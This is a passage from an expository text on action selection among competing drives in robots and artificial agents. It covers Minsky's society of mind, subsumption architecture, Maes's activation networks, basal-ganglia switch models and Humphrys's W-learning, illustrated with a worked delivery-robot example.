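Designers can check some of these postings. The builders of HWIM, another speech system of the 1970s, calibrated each knowledge source's ratings against its record on test data. Designers could check Caution's claims about blocked corridors and Delivery's predictions of its own future rewards in the same way. But they cannot learn from past events how many parcels are worth one collision, so they cannot use calibration to decide how much weight each drive should have.

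Permission to write on a control blackboard would give a module more influence than any single proposal could. If the Delivery module could post a focus such as "prefer actions that move parcels", the focus would change the ratings of every module's proposals, and the scheduler would keep applying it until something removed it. BB1 can safely let any control knowledge source post a focus because all of these sources serve the same task. With competing drives, the designer would have to decide which modules, if any, could post one.

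## Minsky's society of mind: conflicts that move upward

In *The Society of Mind* (1986), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, described a mind in which small groups of processes compete at many levels. Unlike a blackboard system, whose scheduler rates everything in the queue, this mind has no single point of choice. When a group cannot settle a conflict, the larger process it belongs to grows weaker, and control may pass to another process.

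The theory grew out of work on a robot that Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students built at MIT in the late 1960s. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes how the robot viewed structures of children's blocks through cameras and copied them with a mechanical hand. It needed hundreds of small programs, such as Move, See and Grasp, and no method of seeing worked well by itself.

In his *Glossary and Bibliography*, Minsky defines an *agent* as any part of the mind simple enough to understand by itself, and an *agency* as a group of parts considered in terms of what it accomplishes as a unit. Most agents have no drive. Grasp, for example, closes the hand only when another agent activates it. The closest match to a module with a drive is the proto-specialist, Minsky's term for a large agency that is present from birth and deals with a need such as food, warmth or defence.

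### A child with building blocks

The essay *Conflict* describes a child who likes to build towers and also to knock them down. An agent called Builder adds blocks, and another called Wrecker smashes the tower. Wrecker may activate Builder because it needs a tower to smash. Eventually the tower is high enough for Wrecker, but Builder would still add more blocks.

Minsky finds it more realistic that a higher-level agent, Play-with-Blocks, activated both Builder and Wrecker than that Wrecker activated Builder. If Wrecker had activated Builder, the simplest policy would be to let Wrecker decide. Play-with-Blocks competes with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals, and all three belong to Play. Play competes with Eat and Sleep, so a conflict can move upward through these levels.

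1. Builder and Wrecker remain in conflict over the tower.
2. The longer this lasts, the weaker Play-with-Blocks becomes, and the less it can suppress Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals.
3. If the conflict continues, Play becomes weaker too.
4. Eat or Sleep takes control, and the child leaves the blocks.

Minsky calls this the principle of noncompromise. In his original wording, which Nygren quotes in *Glossary of Terms*, the conflicting agents are then "dismissed". Nothing has determined whether the tower was high enough. Builder and Wrecker don't debate the matter, as two language models might. Singh writes that Minsky and Papert regarded agents as too simple to understand the languages of most other agents.

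The principle limits how long a module with an internal conflict can keep control. Suppose the delivery robot's Delivery module contained two route planners, one proposing the left corridor and the other the right. With an ordinary arbiter, this conflict could leave the robot standing still for as long as Delivery kept control. Under noncompromise, Delivery would lose strength until Recharge took over, and the robot would at least charge its battery.

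The drawback is that conflict among a drive's parts weakens the drive, however urgent it is. If an animal's Escape agency contains Run and Hide, and the two conflict while a predator approaches, the principle weakens Escape in favour of Eat. A working system would need some way to exempt emergencies.

### How one agent locks out the others

Noncompromise requires agents that can suppress their rivals. Minsky explains how they might do so in the essay *Cross-Exclusion*, which begins with a simpler scheme that fails. In this scheme, a central marketplace always gives control to the most urgent need. An animal that is very hungry and almost as thirsty would walk to the North Plain and take a bite of food, which would make thirst more urgent. It would then walk all the way to South Lake, take a sip, and have to turn back for food. It would keep walking between the two while both needs grew.

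This is dithering, and it is deadly because the food and water are far apart. The same rule would work well enough if they were side by side. Holding the market less often would reduce the dithering, but the animal would respond more slowly to emergencies.

In cross-exclusion, each agent in a group sends inhibitory signals to all the others. As an agent weakens, it inhibits its rivals less, so a small initial difference grows. Minsky gives no formula, but a simple one shows the effect. Suppose that at each step, each agent's strength falls by half of its rival's current strength. Two agents that start at 10 and 9 fall to 5.5 and 4, then to 3.5 and 1.25, and then to about 2.9 and 0, which leaves the winner weaker than it started but unopposed.

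The winner stays active until a strong outside signal displaces it, and weaker signals have almost no effect. So hunger would remain in control after the first bite. The same resistance could block a faint but important signal, such as the distant sound of a predator. Later researchers studied this kind of inhibition in robots and animal brains.

Minsky suggests that cross-exclusion could be the basis for noncompromise where competing agents lie close together in the brain. The two ideas fit together if conflict among an agent's subordinates reduces how strongly that agent inhibits its rivals. A small loss of strength in Play-with-Blocks could then start a runaway shift towards Play-with-Dolls.

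### New managers for old agents

A conflict can also lead to a better answer if the right agent takes over. Minsky's main example comes from the psychologist Jean Piaget, whose tests he describes in *Piaget's Experiments*. A child agrees that two short, wide jars hold equal amounts of water. The experimenter then pours the water from one jar into a tall, thin jar and asks which has more. Younger children usually choose the tall one, while older children say the amounts are equal.

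Minsky's explanation uses the Society-of-More, a group of agents that compares quantities. Tall responds to height and answers "more", Thin responds to narrowness and answers "less", and Confined responds to whether anyone has added or removed anything. The younger child gives Tall priority, which works for most everyday comparisons, but Minsky notes in *Priorities* that no fixed order is right every time.

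In *Papert's Principle*, Minsky (1988) gives the older child two new administrative agents, Appearance and History. Appearance manages Tall and Thin. It passes on the answer of whichever one is active, but gives no answer when both are. In that case, History decides on the basis of Confined. The outcome depends on which agents are grouped together.

| Arrangement | What happens when the water is in the tall, thin jar | Answer |
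|---|---|---|
| Tall has priority | Tall overrides the others | More |
| Tall and Thin share a manager | They conflict, so Confined decides | The same |
| Tall and Confined share a manager | They conflict, so Thin decides | Less |

Minsky comments only that the last grouping would make things worse. The answer "less" follows if its manager also withdraws when its agents conflict.

All three arrangements use the same agents, Tall, Thin and Confined. This illustrates Papert's principle that some of the most important steps in mental growth depend less on gaining new skills than on finding new ways to manage existing ones. Minsky adds that the processes that group agents must somehow use the similarities between them. Tall and Thin, for example, belong together because both concern how something looks. He does not explain how a mind would detect such similarities.

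The full society has more layers. In *The Society-of-More*, the child sees a row of eggs that someone has spread out. The row is longer but less dense, so the spatial agents conflict and their manager withdraws. A numerical agency then decides if the child can count, and otherwise History decides. In *About Piaget's Experiments*, Minsky agrees that a conflict between Appearance and History would paralyse the society unless it had still more levels and alternatives.

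Piaget's tests show that children's answers change with age, but they don't show that new managers cause the change. Minsky rules out the explanation that young children merely misunderstand the word "more", because most of them also reach for the taller jar when nobody uses words. *Education and Development* describes a girl who said that one jar looked fuller, but advised the experimenter to ask her brother, because "He has conservation already." Minsky takes this as a sign that a child can have many of the necessary parts without the organisation. This is only one case, and the girl might only have repeated what she had heard at home.

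The example is also easier than a conflict between drives, because Confined has information that settles the question about the water, while no agent has information that settles whether a child should play or eat. A new manager in the delivery robot could still help, for instance by letting Caution compete only when people are nearby, but would not settle how much a collision matters compared with a late parcel.

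### Parts that watch other parts

Some of Minsky's agents supervise other agents. In the essay *B-Brains*, he divides the brain into an A-brain, which senses and acts on the world, and a B-brain, which senses and acts only on the A-brain. If A keeps repeating itself, B makes it stop, and if A is absorbed in details, B shifts it to a broader view. B can do this without knowing anything about A's goals, much as a management consultant can help a client without understanding every detail of the client's profession.

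A B-brain could therefore help the animal that walks between the North Plain and South Lake. It would only need to detect the repetition, not measure hunger or thirst. But repetition is sometimes right. Minsky's example is a person adding a long column of numbers, whose B-brain interrupts the task because it looks like a loop. He also warns that the whole system might become unstable if A and B monitored each other too closely.

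Other supervisors respond to particular mistakes. In *From Pain to Suffering* (2005), a draft chapter of his later book *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky calls them critics and distinguishes them by when they act.

- A *corrector* stops an action that has begun, such as moving a hand towards a flame.
- A *suppressor* blocks the action while the person is still considering it.
- A *censor* acts so early that the idea of touching the flame never occurs.
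- A *self-controller* detects that someone keeps abandoning a plan.

Correctors and suppressors take time, because the person has to think of something else to do. A censor can save time by steering thought away from the bad option, but it needs a record of the steps that led to earlier mistakes. Too many critics can make a person so cautious that they rarely have new ideas.

Another draft chapter, *The Self* (2005), combines critics with *selectors*. A critic recognises a type of situation, and a selector switches on a set of mental resources suited to it. Minsky calls such a set a way to think. A person with a new problem might first switch most critics off to collect ideas, then switch many on to examine them, then pursue one idea until a critic detects a problem.

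Unlike the delivery robot's arbiter, a critic can work with information about only one type of mistake, and a selector changes which resources are active without choosing each action. Minsky gives two reasons for spreading control this way. First, as an organisation grows, its head understands less of it and has to rely more on subordinates. Second, it is safer, because a resource that could always enforce its own goals would make the rest of the mind serve it. If it could completely suppress an instinctive drive, the person might starve or never sleep.

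Minsky describes severe pain as a real case of one goal taking over. Joan, a character in the draft, has an important report to finish, but the pain in her knee keeps interrupting her until she can think of nothing else. The interruption is useful if she can remove the cause. If she can't, the pain keeps taking up mental resources, including those she needs to find a remedy. Minsky presents this as a theory and acknowledges that it would be hard to demonstrate.

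Minsky's alternative still has a kind of centre. He concedes that if the machinery controlling critics and selectors failed, the rest of the mind might fall into disorder or get stuck in a single way of thinking. Many separate critics recognise situations, but something must still decide what happens when two respond at once and call for different ways to think.

### From sketch to working program

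Minsky writes in *Avalanche Effects* that few of his schemes would work if built exactly as described. If each agent activates several others, activity spreads until all the agents interfere with one another. Besides cross-exclusion, he proposes limiting a resource that every agent needs. In an early machine called Snarc, he had capped the total electric current so that only a few agents could be active at once. Another remedy is a device that measures total activity and inhibits every agent in proportion. In the glossary, he adds that nobody had yet simulated the theories, partly because computers were too small and partly because the theories "are not specified clearly enough".

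A programmer who tried to implement noncompromise would have to choose how quickly a conflict weakens each agency, because the child's behaviour depends on this rate and Minsky never gives it. Suppose Play-with-Blocks has a strength of 8 and Play-with-Dolls 5.5, while Play has 7 and Eat 5. The conflict over the tower weakens Play-with-Blocks by 1 point a minute. If it weakens Play by half a point a minute, Play-with-Dolls takes over after two and a half minutes. If it weakens Play by a full point a minute, Eat takes over after two. The programmer would first have to decide what it means for an agent to weaken, because Minsky assumes in the glossary that every agent is either fully on or fully off. The strength of an agency might be the number of its agents that are active.

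Even the principle has more than one version. In the story of the child, Eat takes over for reasons unrelated to the tower. In the glossary, the principle is to ignore two conflicting agencies and give control to an independent one. Singh describes a manager that looks for an agent with a different perspective, from which the conflict disappears. Confined provides such a perspective in the water-jar test, but Eat does not provide one for the conflict over the tower.

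Singh, who was working with Minsky when he wrote his review, found few attempts to implement much of the theory. The book directly inspired a planning system that Pattie Maes built from distributed agents. Robert Hearn used several of Minsky's mechanisms for representing knowledge to control a simulated robot, and then began a programming language based on Minsky's theory of memory. These programs show that parts of the book can run on a computer, but Singh does not report that any of them tested noncompromise against another way of resolving conflicts.

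He defends the book as a framework whose details others were meant to supply. Minsky had already argued in 1977 that a theory's details miss the point if machines that use it cannot be made to think. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, he attributes intelligence to a large collection of imperfect methods that can replace one another when they fail, rather than to any "single, perfect principle." On this view, the book offers a range of mechanisms, and it is a mistake to expect one complete algorithm from it.

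That is a fair description of the book's aim, but it makes the theory hard to test. Noncompromise explains why a child drops the blocks and goes to eat, and cross-exclusion explains why a hungry child keeps playing. A repertoire of mechanisms predicts behaviour only if it has rules for when each one applies, and Minsky mostly leaves those rules to critics and managers that a mind has yet to learn.

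Soar, a general problem-solving program that Allen Newell and others developed, may be the working system most similar to Minsky's society of mind. Newell wanted a small set of basic mechanisms, the opposite of Minsky's approach, and Soar went through a series of implementations. Yet Minsky noticed a similarity. When Soar reaches an impasse, it selects a new problem space, a different framework for working on the difficulty, much as a manager responds to a conflict by calling on new agents. At least that part of Minsky's idea is therefore precise enough to program.

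## Fixed priorities, mutual inhibition and sticking with a choice

An arbiter can choose between modules without comparing the long-term values of their actions. It can follow a fixed order of priority, let the modules strengthen and weaken one another until one wins, or use a dedicated switch that responds to how urgent each module's claim currently is.

### A fixed order of priority

Suppose each of the delivery robot's modules requests control only under certain conditions: Caution when people are close, Recharge when the battery is low, and Delivery whenever the robot has a parcel. The arbiter gives control to the highest module on its list that is requesting it, and the robot performs the action that module ranks highest.

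| Order of priority | Crowded corridor, low battery, parcel on board | The same, but the corridor is clear |
|---|---|---|
| Caution, Recharge, Delivery | Wait | Recharge |
| Caution, Delivery, Recharge | Wait | Deliver |
| Recharge first | Recharge | Recharge |
| Delivery first | Deliver | Deliver |

Reordering the list produces three different actions in the crowded corridor, although every module's Q-values stay the same. The sizes of those values have no effect. Caution would make the robot wait even if its Q-values were 4.1 for waiting and 4 for recharging. A module low on the list may also never control the robot. With Caution first, the robot waits until its battery is flat if the corridor stays crowded.

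In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (1986) built priority into a robot's wiring and called the design a subsumption architecture. Layer 0 keeps the robot from touching anything, layer 1 makes it wander, and layer 2 makes it head for distant places that look reachable. Further layers would build maps and carry out plans. The engineer debugs layer 0 and never alters it again. Layer 1 can read layer 0's signals and replace some with its own, which Brooks calls suppression. Layer 0 keeps running, so the robot still avoids obstacles if a higher layer fails to produce a command in time.

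Every other layer can override the one that prevents collisions, but suppression replaces only particular signals, not the whole layer. Brooks's Avoid module treats each point the sonar detects as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of the distance. It adds these forces to the heading it receives and steers in the resulting direction. Another module can therefore change the heading while Avoid still bends the path around obstacles, so even this early priority scheme combined some proposals instead of choosing between them.

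Brooks recognised that the importance of a goal often depends on the situation. A robot that inspects railway sleepers has to leave the track when a train approaches, while still keeping its balance. In a later paper, *Integrated Systems Based on Behaviors*, he used a scheme based on hormones to let priorities change. He tried it on Attila, a six-legged robot with 150 sensors. Any process in the robot can raise the level of a condition, such as "panic", on a scale from 0 to 15. The level then decays by a twelfth of a unit per second by default, so a full-strength panic takes three minutes to fade. These levels determine how easily each behaviour switches on. After a walk over rough ground, for example, a touch on Attila's whisker was more likely to trigger a fearful response.

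The slow decay gives the robot a rough memory of recent circumstances, which a fixed priority list lacks. At that point Brooks had written only Attila's behaviours for survival and walking, and he offers no measured comparison with fixed priorities. He also expected the number of hormones to stay small, because the interactions among many would be hard to manage.

### Activation that spreads through a network

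In Maes's *How to Do the Right Thing* (1989), selection emerges as modules activate and inhibit one another, without anyone writing an order of priority. The overview *Maes – Agent Network Architecture* explains that the designer specifies each module's preconditions, which must hold before it can run, and its postconditions, which hold afterwards. These conditions determine the links between modules. Each module also has an activation level, a number representing its current relevance.

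Here is how such a network might make the delivery robot recharge, with invented numbers.

1. The low battery gives the module "Plug in" 10 units of activation, and the parcel gives "Deliver" 5.
2. "Plug in" cannot run, because its precondition "at the charger" is false. It passes 6 units to "Drive to charger", whose postcondition would make it true.
3. "Drive to charger" now has more activation than "Deliver", so it runs.
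4. When the robot arrives, "Plug in" can run. It also inhibits "Deliver", which would take the robot away from the charger.

The robot drives to the charger and then plugs in, although no part of the system stores that sequence as a plan. Minsky's cross-exclusion also uses inhibition to produce a winner, but it has no links that pass activation back to a preparatory step.

The agent's behaviour depends on several network-wide parameters. In *Adaptive Action Selection*, Maes lists some of the trade-offs they control, including one between inertia and adaptivity. An agent with more inertia is more likely to stay with its current course but slower to respond to change. Maes also describes an experiment in which the system tuned these parameters automatically.

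Tyrrell's *An Evaluation of Maes's Bottom-Up Mechanism for Behavior Selection* (1994) tested the network in a simulated animal and found several deficiencies. Bryson's *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* mentions one of them, which is that the network doesn't favour acts that satisfy a need, such as eating, over acts that only prepare for it, such as walking towards food. As a result, the animal can reach food and then leave without eating.

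### A switch modelled on the basal ganglia

At rest, the output of the basal ganglia constantly inhibits the pathways that produce movement, and the basal ganglia appear to select actions by lifting this inhibition. In *Simulated Dopamine Modulation of a Neurorobotic Model of the Basal Ganglia*, Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2024) use a model in which each possible action has its own channel. The input to a channel is the action's *salience*, a single number for how strongly the surroundings and the animal's needs support that action.

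A salient action excites cells in the striatum, the main input area of the basal ganglia, and these cells reduce the inhibition on that action's channel. The subthalamic nucleus excites the output of all the channels, which increases the inhibition on the others. A third area keeps these two effects in balance as the number of competing actions changes. A feedback loop through the thalamus and cortex strengthens the winning channel and helps it stay selected.

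Prescott and colleagues list four requirements for good selection.

- The most salient action should win, other things being equal.
- The winner should have full control of the body, without interference from other actions.
- A small lead should be enough for a fast and decisive changeover.
- The winner should be able to keep control at a lower salience than it needed to gain it.

The last two requirements conflict, because the more protection the current action has, the larger the lead a rival needs to replace it. A designer has to decide how large that lead should be.

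### Dithering between hunger and thirst

Suppose Minsky's animal, which dithers between food and water, needs four minutes to walk from one to the other. Hunger and thirst each rise by 1 point per minute, but hunger falls by 3 during a minute of eating and thirst falls by 3 during a minute of drinking. The animal reconsiders every minute and attends to the greater need. It starts beside the food with hunger at 10 and thirst at 9.

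After one minute of eating, hunger is 7 and thirst is 10, so the animal leaves for the water. It arrives with hunger at 11 and thirst at 14. One minute of drinking brings thirst down to 11, but hunger has reached 12, and the animal walks back. Ten minutes after it started, it is back at the food and both needs are 6 points higher.

If whichever need the animal is attending to gets a bonus of 6, the animal eats for two minutes, until thirst exceeds hunger by more than 6, and then walks to the water. After that, it spends four minutes at each place.

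| Minute | Hunger and thirst without a bonus | Hunger and thirst with a bonus of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 and 9 | 10 and 9 |
| 10 | 16 and 15 | 12 and 3 |
| 20 | 22 and 21 | 6 and 13 |
| 30 | 28 and 27 | 16 and 7 |

With the bonus, the needs rise and fall but never exceed 16, instead of climbing until the animal dies. A bonus of 2 would be too small, because the animal would spend only two minutes at each place and both needs would still climb, though roughly half as fast. The right size for the bonus depends on how long each changeover takes.

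The same bonus can delay an escape. Suppose a predator appears just as the animal starts a meal with hunger at 16. The urgency of fleeing is 12 and rises by 3 per minute. Without the bonus, the animal flees after one minute, when fleeing is at 15 and eating is at 13. With the bonus, eating is at 19, so the animal stays for another minute.

One solution is to let emergencies bypass the bonus. Scheutz and Andronache, in *Architectural Mechanisms for Dynamic Changes of Behavior Selection Strategies in Behavior-Based Systems*, describe alarms that have their own connections to sensors and motors and can interrupt any behaviour. The system can then persist with its choice in ordinary conflicts and still respond quickly to danger. But a false alarm would also interrupt the current activity, so the alarms need reliable triggers.

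### Varying dopamine in a robot

Prescott and colleagues tested their basal ganglia model on a small wheeled robot with a gripper. Its task resembles the behaviour of a hungry rat in an unfamiliar arena. The robot first stays near the walls, then later collects a foil-covered cylinder, which represents food, and puts it down in a lit corner, which represents a nest. Its simulated fear falls with time, while its simulated hunger rises until it deposits a cylinder.

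Five modules control the robot: one seeks cylinders, one picks them up, one deposits them, one seeks walls and one follows walls. Each module computes its own salience from what the robot senses and from the two drives. It also adds a "busy" signal while it has control, which works like the bonus for the hungry animal. The model then calculates a gate for each module:

e = 1 − y / y₀

where y is the inhibition on the module's channel and y₀ is its resting level. The gate cannot go below 0 or above 1. The robot multiplies the module's motor command by e and adds up the results from all five modules. If the inhibition falls to a quarter of its resting level, the gate is 0.75 and the module's command has three-quarters of its full strength.

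The researchers represented the background level of dopamine, a chemical the basal ganglia need to work properly, by a number λ between 0 and 0.5. They multiplied the input to the cells that release actions by 1 + λ, and the input to the cells that hold actions back by 1 − λ. A higher λ makes it easier to release an action, and also to release two at once.

The study's preprint describes five 120-second trials at each of 18 levels of λ. A trial counted as a success if the robot found and followed a wall and later deposited a cylinder in a nest corner. The robot succeeded in all 30 trials with λ between 0.20 and 0.28, and in none of the 20 trials with λ between 0.03 and 0.12. Results were mostly mixed from 0.31 to 0.43, and every trial failed at 0.46.

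With too little simulated dopamine, the gates opened only partly. The robot moved slowly, and at the lowest level it stood still for an average of 38 seconds per trial, even though its drives were strong enough to make it act. Some actions also ended too early. At a λ of 0.12, the robot failed to raise its gripper arm after a pickup in 80 per cent of trials. Its sensors then registered the lowered arm as an obstacle, and it circled slowly until the trial ended.

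With too much, losing modules still affected the robot's movements. To measure the effect, the researchers ran another 90 trials with a winner-take-all filter, which set the winner's gate to 1 and all the others to 0. At levels of 0.31 and above, the robot with the filter followed the wall for an average of 45.4 seconds before seeking cylinders. Without the filter, it switched after 31.7 seconds, because the cylinder-seeking module was already pulling it slightly off course. The robot then lost contact with the wall, which lowered the salience of wall-following, and cylinder-seeking won.

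This comparison is the most useful part of the study for a designer. Blending two commands made the robot switch behaviours early rather than compromise between them, because its movements altered what it sensed next. At levels of 0.40 and 0.43, successful runs averaged 21.3 separate bouts of behaviour without the filter and 9.2 with it. The task required at least seven.

How well a given λ worked depended on how hungry the robot was. At 0.15, the robot tended to fail when it found a cylinder early, while its simulated hunger was still low. At 0.40 and 0.43, it tended to fail when it found one late, because strong hunger then made several modules salient at once. Persistence also varied, and in tests of the model without the robot, a rival sometimes needed 1.76 times the salience of the current action to displace it. No single level of protection for the current action will therefore suit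 every situation. These results come from one robot and one task, with five trials for most values of λ, so they are better evidence about this kind of switch than about dopamine in animals.

### Two comparisons in a simulated world

Tyrrell built a much harder test in software, because the robots of the early 1990s were too limited in what they could sense and do to face a complicated choice. His simulated animal must find water and three kinds of nutrition, escape from cats and birds of prey, avoid cliffs and passing herds, groom, sleep in its den and mate. It often misperceives anything that is not right next to it. Its score is the number of times it mates in its lifetime. Tyrrell left learning out so that he could compare the selection schemes themselves.

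Tyrrell tested five schemes: one that calculated a drive for each need, the ethologist Konrad Lorenz's hydraulic model, Maes's network, a network by Rosenblatt and Payton, and his own extension of Rosenblatt and Payton's network, which scored best. In the last two, activation flows from needs such as safety and thirst down to individual actions, and the system chooses only among the actions. If safety favours going north and thirst favours going east, the system can choose north-east as a compromise. A scheme that first chose between safety and thirst would lose this option. Tyrrell's extension added penalties for distant or uncertain rewards and changed how the network combined support for an action with opposition to it. He considered the result close to optimal.

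Bryson disagreed that an animal needs to weigh everything all the time. Her program, Edmund, ranks its drives by priority. In an early version, the order was fleeing, mating, going home in the evening, looking around, using food or water, and sleeping. On each cycle, the highest drive whose trigger is satisfied performs one small step of its plan. Some drives then pause for at least five cycles. Below the top level, Edmund follows one branch of a plan and ignores the rest.

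Bryson's first version only pursued mates. On average, it lived less than half a day but mated slightly more than twice, which already beat Tyrrell's best version of Maes's network. Bryson used Tyrrell's four worlds and then versions of them with much less food. The table gives the average number of matings for the finished program and for Tyrrell's network.

| World | Edmund, normal food | Tyrrell's network, normal food | Edmund, scarce food | Tyrrell's network, scarce food |
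|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Altered visibility | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Poorer navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
| Altered movement and energy costs | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

With normal food, Edmund did significantly better in three worlds and significantly worse in the fourth. It averaged 8.5 against 8.3 over all four, a difference that Bryson reports was not significant. With scarce food, it averaged 8.3 against 6.1, a significant lead.

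The normal-food result is also hard to interpret because Bryson tuned her program to beat a known score. At first, Edmund reached about 65 per cent of the network's score. She then watched the animal step by step and fixed what went wrong. For example, cats often killed it while it was freezing to avoid detection, so she stopped it from freezing when cats were near. She also tried random settings for six thresholds in 4,400 trials, and the best set raised the score by 25 per cent. The scarce-food worlds, which she presents as an additional test, are better evidence that Edmund copes with changed conditions.

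Her stronger argument is that Edmund was simpler. It had 26 thresholds, 20 of which used one of four standard values, while Tyrrell's network had 264 weights and 339 nodes. A small system may perform better in practice, even though it uses less information, if a designer can find good settings for it more easily. But a simple priority order does not guarantee a good result. The strict priority program that Humphrys wrote by hand did worse than his learned switch.

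Edmund still made some compromises. When the animal ran after a mate, the part of the program that chose its direction also took cliffs and other animals into account. Priority determined which drive controlled the animal, but the module for that drive still weighed several concerns. The comparison therefore supports limiting where a system makes compromises but does not show that compromises are useless.

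### Whether selection needs its own component

Researchers disagree about whether a system needs a specialised part for selection. Brooks suggested in 1994 that good selection might be a consequence of coherent behaviour rather than a cause of it, and he was concerned that selection mechanisms might not scale up to more complex robots. Prescott (2007), in *Forced Moves or Good Tricks in Design Space*, sets out this view and looks for an answer in the evolution of nervous systems.

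The moon jelly, a jellyfish, coordinates swimming and feeding without a central part that chooses between them, which supports the idea that selection can emerge. It has a separate network of nerves for each activity, with few connections between the two. The networks meet at eight clusters of nerve cells around the edge of the body, where activity in the feeding network can slow the swimming rhythm or speed it up.

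Prescott argues that larger nervous systems probably had to develop central structures, because direct connections between modules would take too many resources. If every module inhibits every other, three modules need 6 connections and ten need 90. With a central switch and two connections per module, ten modules need 20. This argument is weaker for software, where connections take few resources. But a central switch is still useful there, because a designer can add a module without revising how the existing ones inhibit one another.

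The disagreement is partly about what counts as a specialised component. Maes describes selection in her network as emergent, but Scheutz and Andronache classify it as explicit because a global algorithm makes the final choice of which module runs. They classify subsumption as implicit because its wiring does the selecting. Tyrrell's network and Edmund both have a definite procedure for choosing the next action, so Bryson's comparison of the two cannot show whether a system would do better without such a procedure.

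A central switch is easy to extend because it needs only one number from each module, the salience of its action. Prescott and colleagues point out that the switch needs no information about what the action is. They set by hand the weights that turn their robot's sensor readings and drives into salience. If those weights overstate one module's urgency, the switch will release that module's action as cleanly as it would release the right one.

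## Letting the strongest claim win

Designers often set a module's urgency by hand, as Prescott and colleagues did for their robot. Humphrys (1995), in *W-learning*, proposed learning it instead. A module that uses Q-learning already has a value for each action, so it can calculate how much a particular choice matters to its drive. The arbiter can then be a simple gate. Each module sends it one action with a strength, W, and the robot performs the action with the highest W.

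Humphrys illustrates the gate with a creature that forages for food. Its Hide module always proposes going to the nest, with a strength of 9. Its Food module proposes going to the food, with a strength of 10 when the creature is carrying nothing and 5 when it already has food. The creature therefore goes out, finds food and takes it home, although neither module has a plan for the whole trip. The strengths in this example are given, but Humphrys developed two main ways for modules to calculate them.

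### Expected value or expected loss

In the simpler method, a module's strength is the value it expects from its own favourite action:

Wᵢ(s) = Qᵢ(s, aᵢ)

where s is the state and aᵢ is the action that module i values most. In the delivery robot's table, Delivery has the largest such value, 10, so the robot delivers. It would do so even if Delivery valued waiting at 9.9, because the rule ignores how good the alternatives are.

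Humphrys uses an example with two modules and two actions to show a drawback of the own-value rule. The first module values the actions at 1.1 and 1, and the second values them at 0 and 0.9. The rule selects the first action, which gives the second module nothing, although the other action would have given the first module only 0.1 less. Larger rewards for the second module would solve the problem in this state, but would make it worse in a state where the two modules' values are swapped.

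In W-learning, a module's strength is what it loses when the robot performs another module's action. Suppose that action leads to reward rᵢ for module i and to a new state s′. The module then moves its strength Wᵢ(s) part of the way towards

Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − (rᵢ + γ max Qᵢ(s′, b))

The first term is the module's estimate of the value of its own action. The bracket contains the reward it received and the discounted value of its best action b in the new state. If the Recharge module estimates the value of recharging at 6, but the robot makes a delivery instead and the bracket comes to 1, the loss is 5. Calculating the loss doesn't require information about what the robot did or which module proposed it, so the method also works for modules with different sensors and actions.

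Only the losing modules update their strengths. The leader loses nothing while it has control, so updating its strength would pull it towards zero until another module overtook it, and the competition would never end. So the leader keeps the strength it built up while it was losing. All strengths start at zero or below, because a module that began with a high strength by chance might never face a challenge.

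A loss can also be negative. Humphrys built a simulated ant whose food-seeking module received a reward for picking up food but had no information about the direction of the nest, where the ant had to drop its load before it could pick up more. Once the ant was carrying food, the food-seeking module therefore gained more from the nest-seeking module's actions than from its own. Its strength fell below zero, and it stopped competing until the ant had unloaded.

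W-learning can produce some persistence without the bonus that kept the hungry animal at its meal. Suppose the discount factor is 0.6 and an animal can drink at the next step for a reward of 1. A one-step delay reduces the value of the drink from 1 to 0.6, a loss of 0.4. If the water is one step further away, the same delay reduces the value from 0.6 to 0.36, a loss of 0.24. The thirst module's strength therefore rises as the animal approaches the water, so the module is more likely to keep control until the animal drinks.

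However, the formula assumes that the module will control every step after the current one. If the arbiter overrules a thirst module twenty times in a row while water is far away, the formula counts twenty small losses, even though the animal never drinks. Humphrys recognises that a module might win control of a state and still never reach the later reward that made the state valuable. He expects the module's growing strength near its goal to prevent this, but that helps only if the animal gets near the goal.

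### Negotiation in a single step

W-learning needs experience to estimate losses. But if all the modules choose from the same actions, each already has a Q-value for the action that another module proposes, so it can calculate its loss immediately. Humphrys calls this version negotiated W-learning.

1. The arbiter picks a module at random as leader and sets its strength to 0.
2. Every other module calculates Wᵢ = Qᵢ(s, aᵢ) − Qᵢ(s, aₖ), where aₖ is the leader's action.
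3. If the largest of these losses exceeds the leader's strength, the module with that loss becomes the leader, with the loss as its strength, and step 2 repeats.
4. Otherwise, the robot performs the leader's action.

The delivery robot's Q-values give these losses:

| Module | Loss if the robot delivers | Loss if it recharges | Loss if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Recharge | 5 | 0 | 1 |
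| Caution | 8 | 4 | 0 |

If Delivery leads first, Recharge would lose 5 and Caution 8, so Caution takes the lead with a strength of 8. Delivery would now lose 7 and Recharge 1. Neither loss exceeds 8, so Caution keeps the lead and the robot waits.

The result is the same from the other starting points. If Recharge leads first, Caution takes over with 4, Delivery replaces it with 7, and Caution returns with 8. Each new leader is stronger than the last, so the negotiation cannot loop. With n modules, it takes at most n + 1 rounds.

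In other cases the starting point does matter. Suppose module A loses 3 if the robot follows module B, B loses 9 if it follows module C, and there are no other losses. A wins if the negotiation starts with B, but B wins if it starts with C. The robot may therefore act differently in two identical situations.

Negotiation can also miss a good compromise. Delivery loses 7 from waiting, while no module would lose more than 4 from recharging. If Recharge leads first, however, Caution replaces it because Caution would lose 4, and Recharge's later losses are too small to win back the lead. Humphrys describes another rule that compares every action and selects the one whose largest loss to any module is smallest, which here would be recharging. He expected it to do even better than negotiated W-learning but did not test it.

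Scaling a module's rewards affects its influence under both the own-value rule and the loss rules. If all of Recharge's values doubled, its loss from delivering would be 10, and negotiation would select recharging. Adding a constant to a module's values affects its influence only under the own-value rule. If all of Recharge's values rose by 5, its own-value strength would be 11, enough to win, but its losses would stay the same.

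Humphrys's simulated ant shows how strongly reward size can affect which module wins. In one version, the predator-avoiding module received 0.17 for shaking off a predator and won 15.75 per cent of the possible states. In another, it received 1.23 and won 49.01 per cent, while the other modules' rewards were almost the same in both versions.

### The house robot

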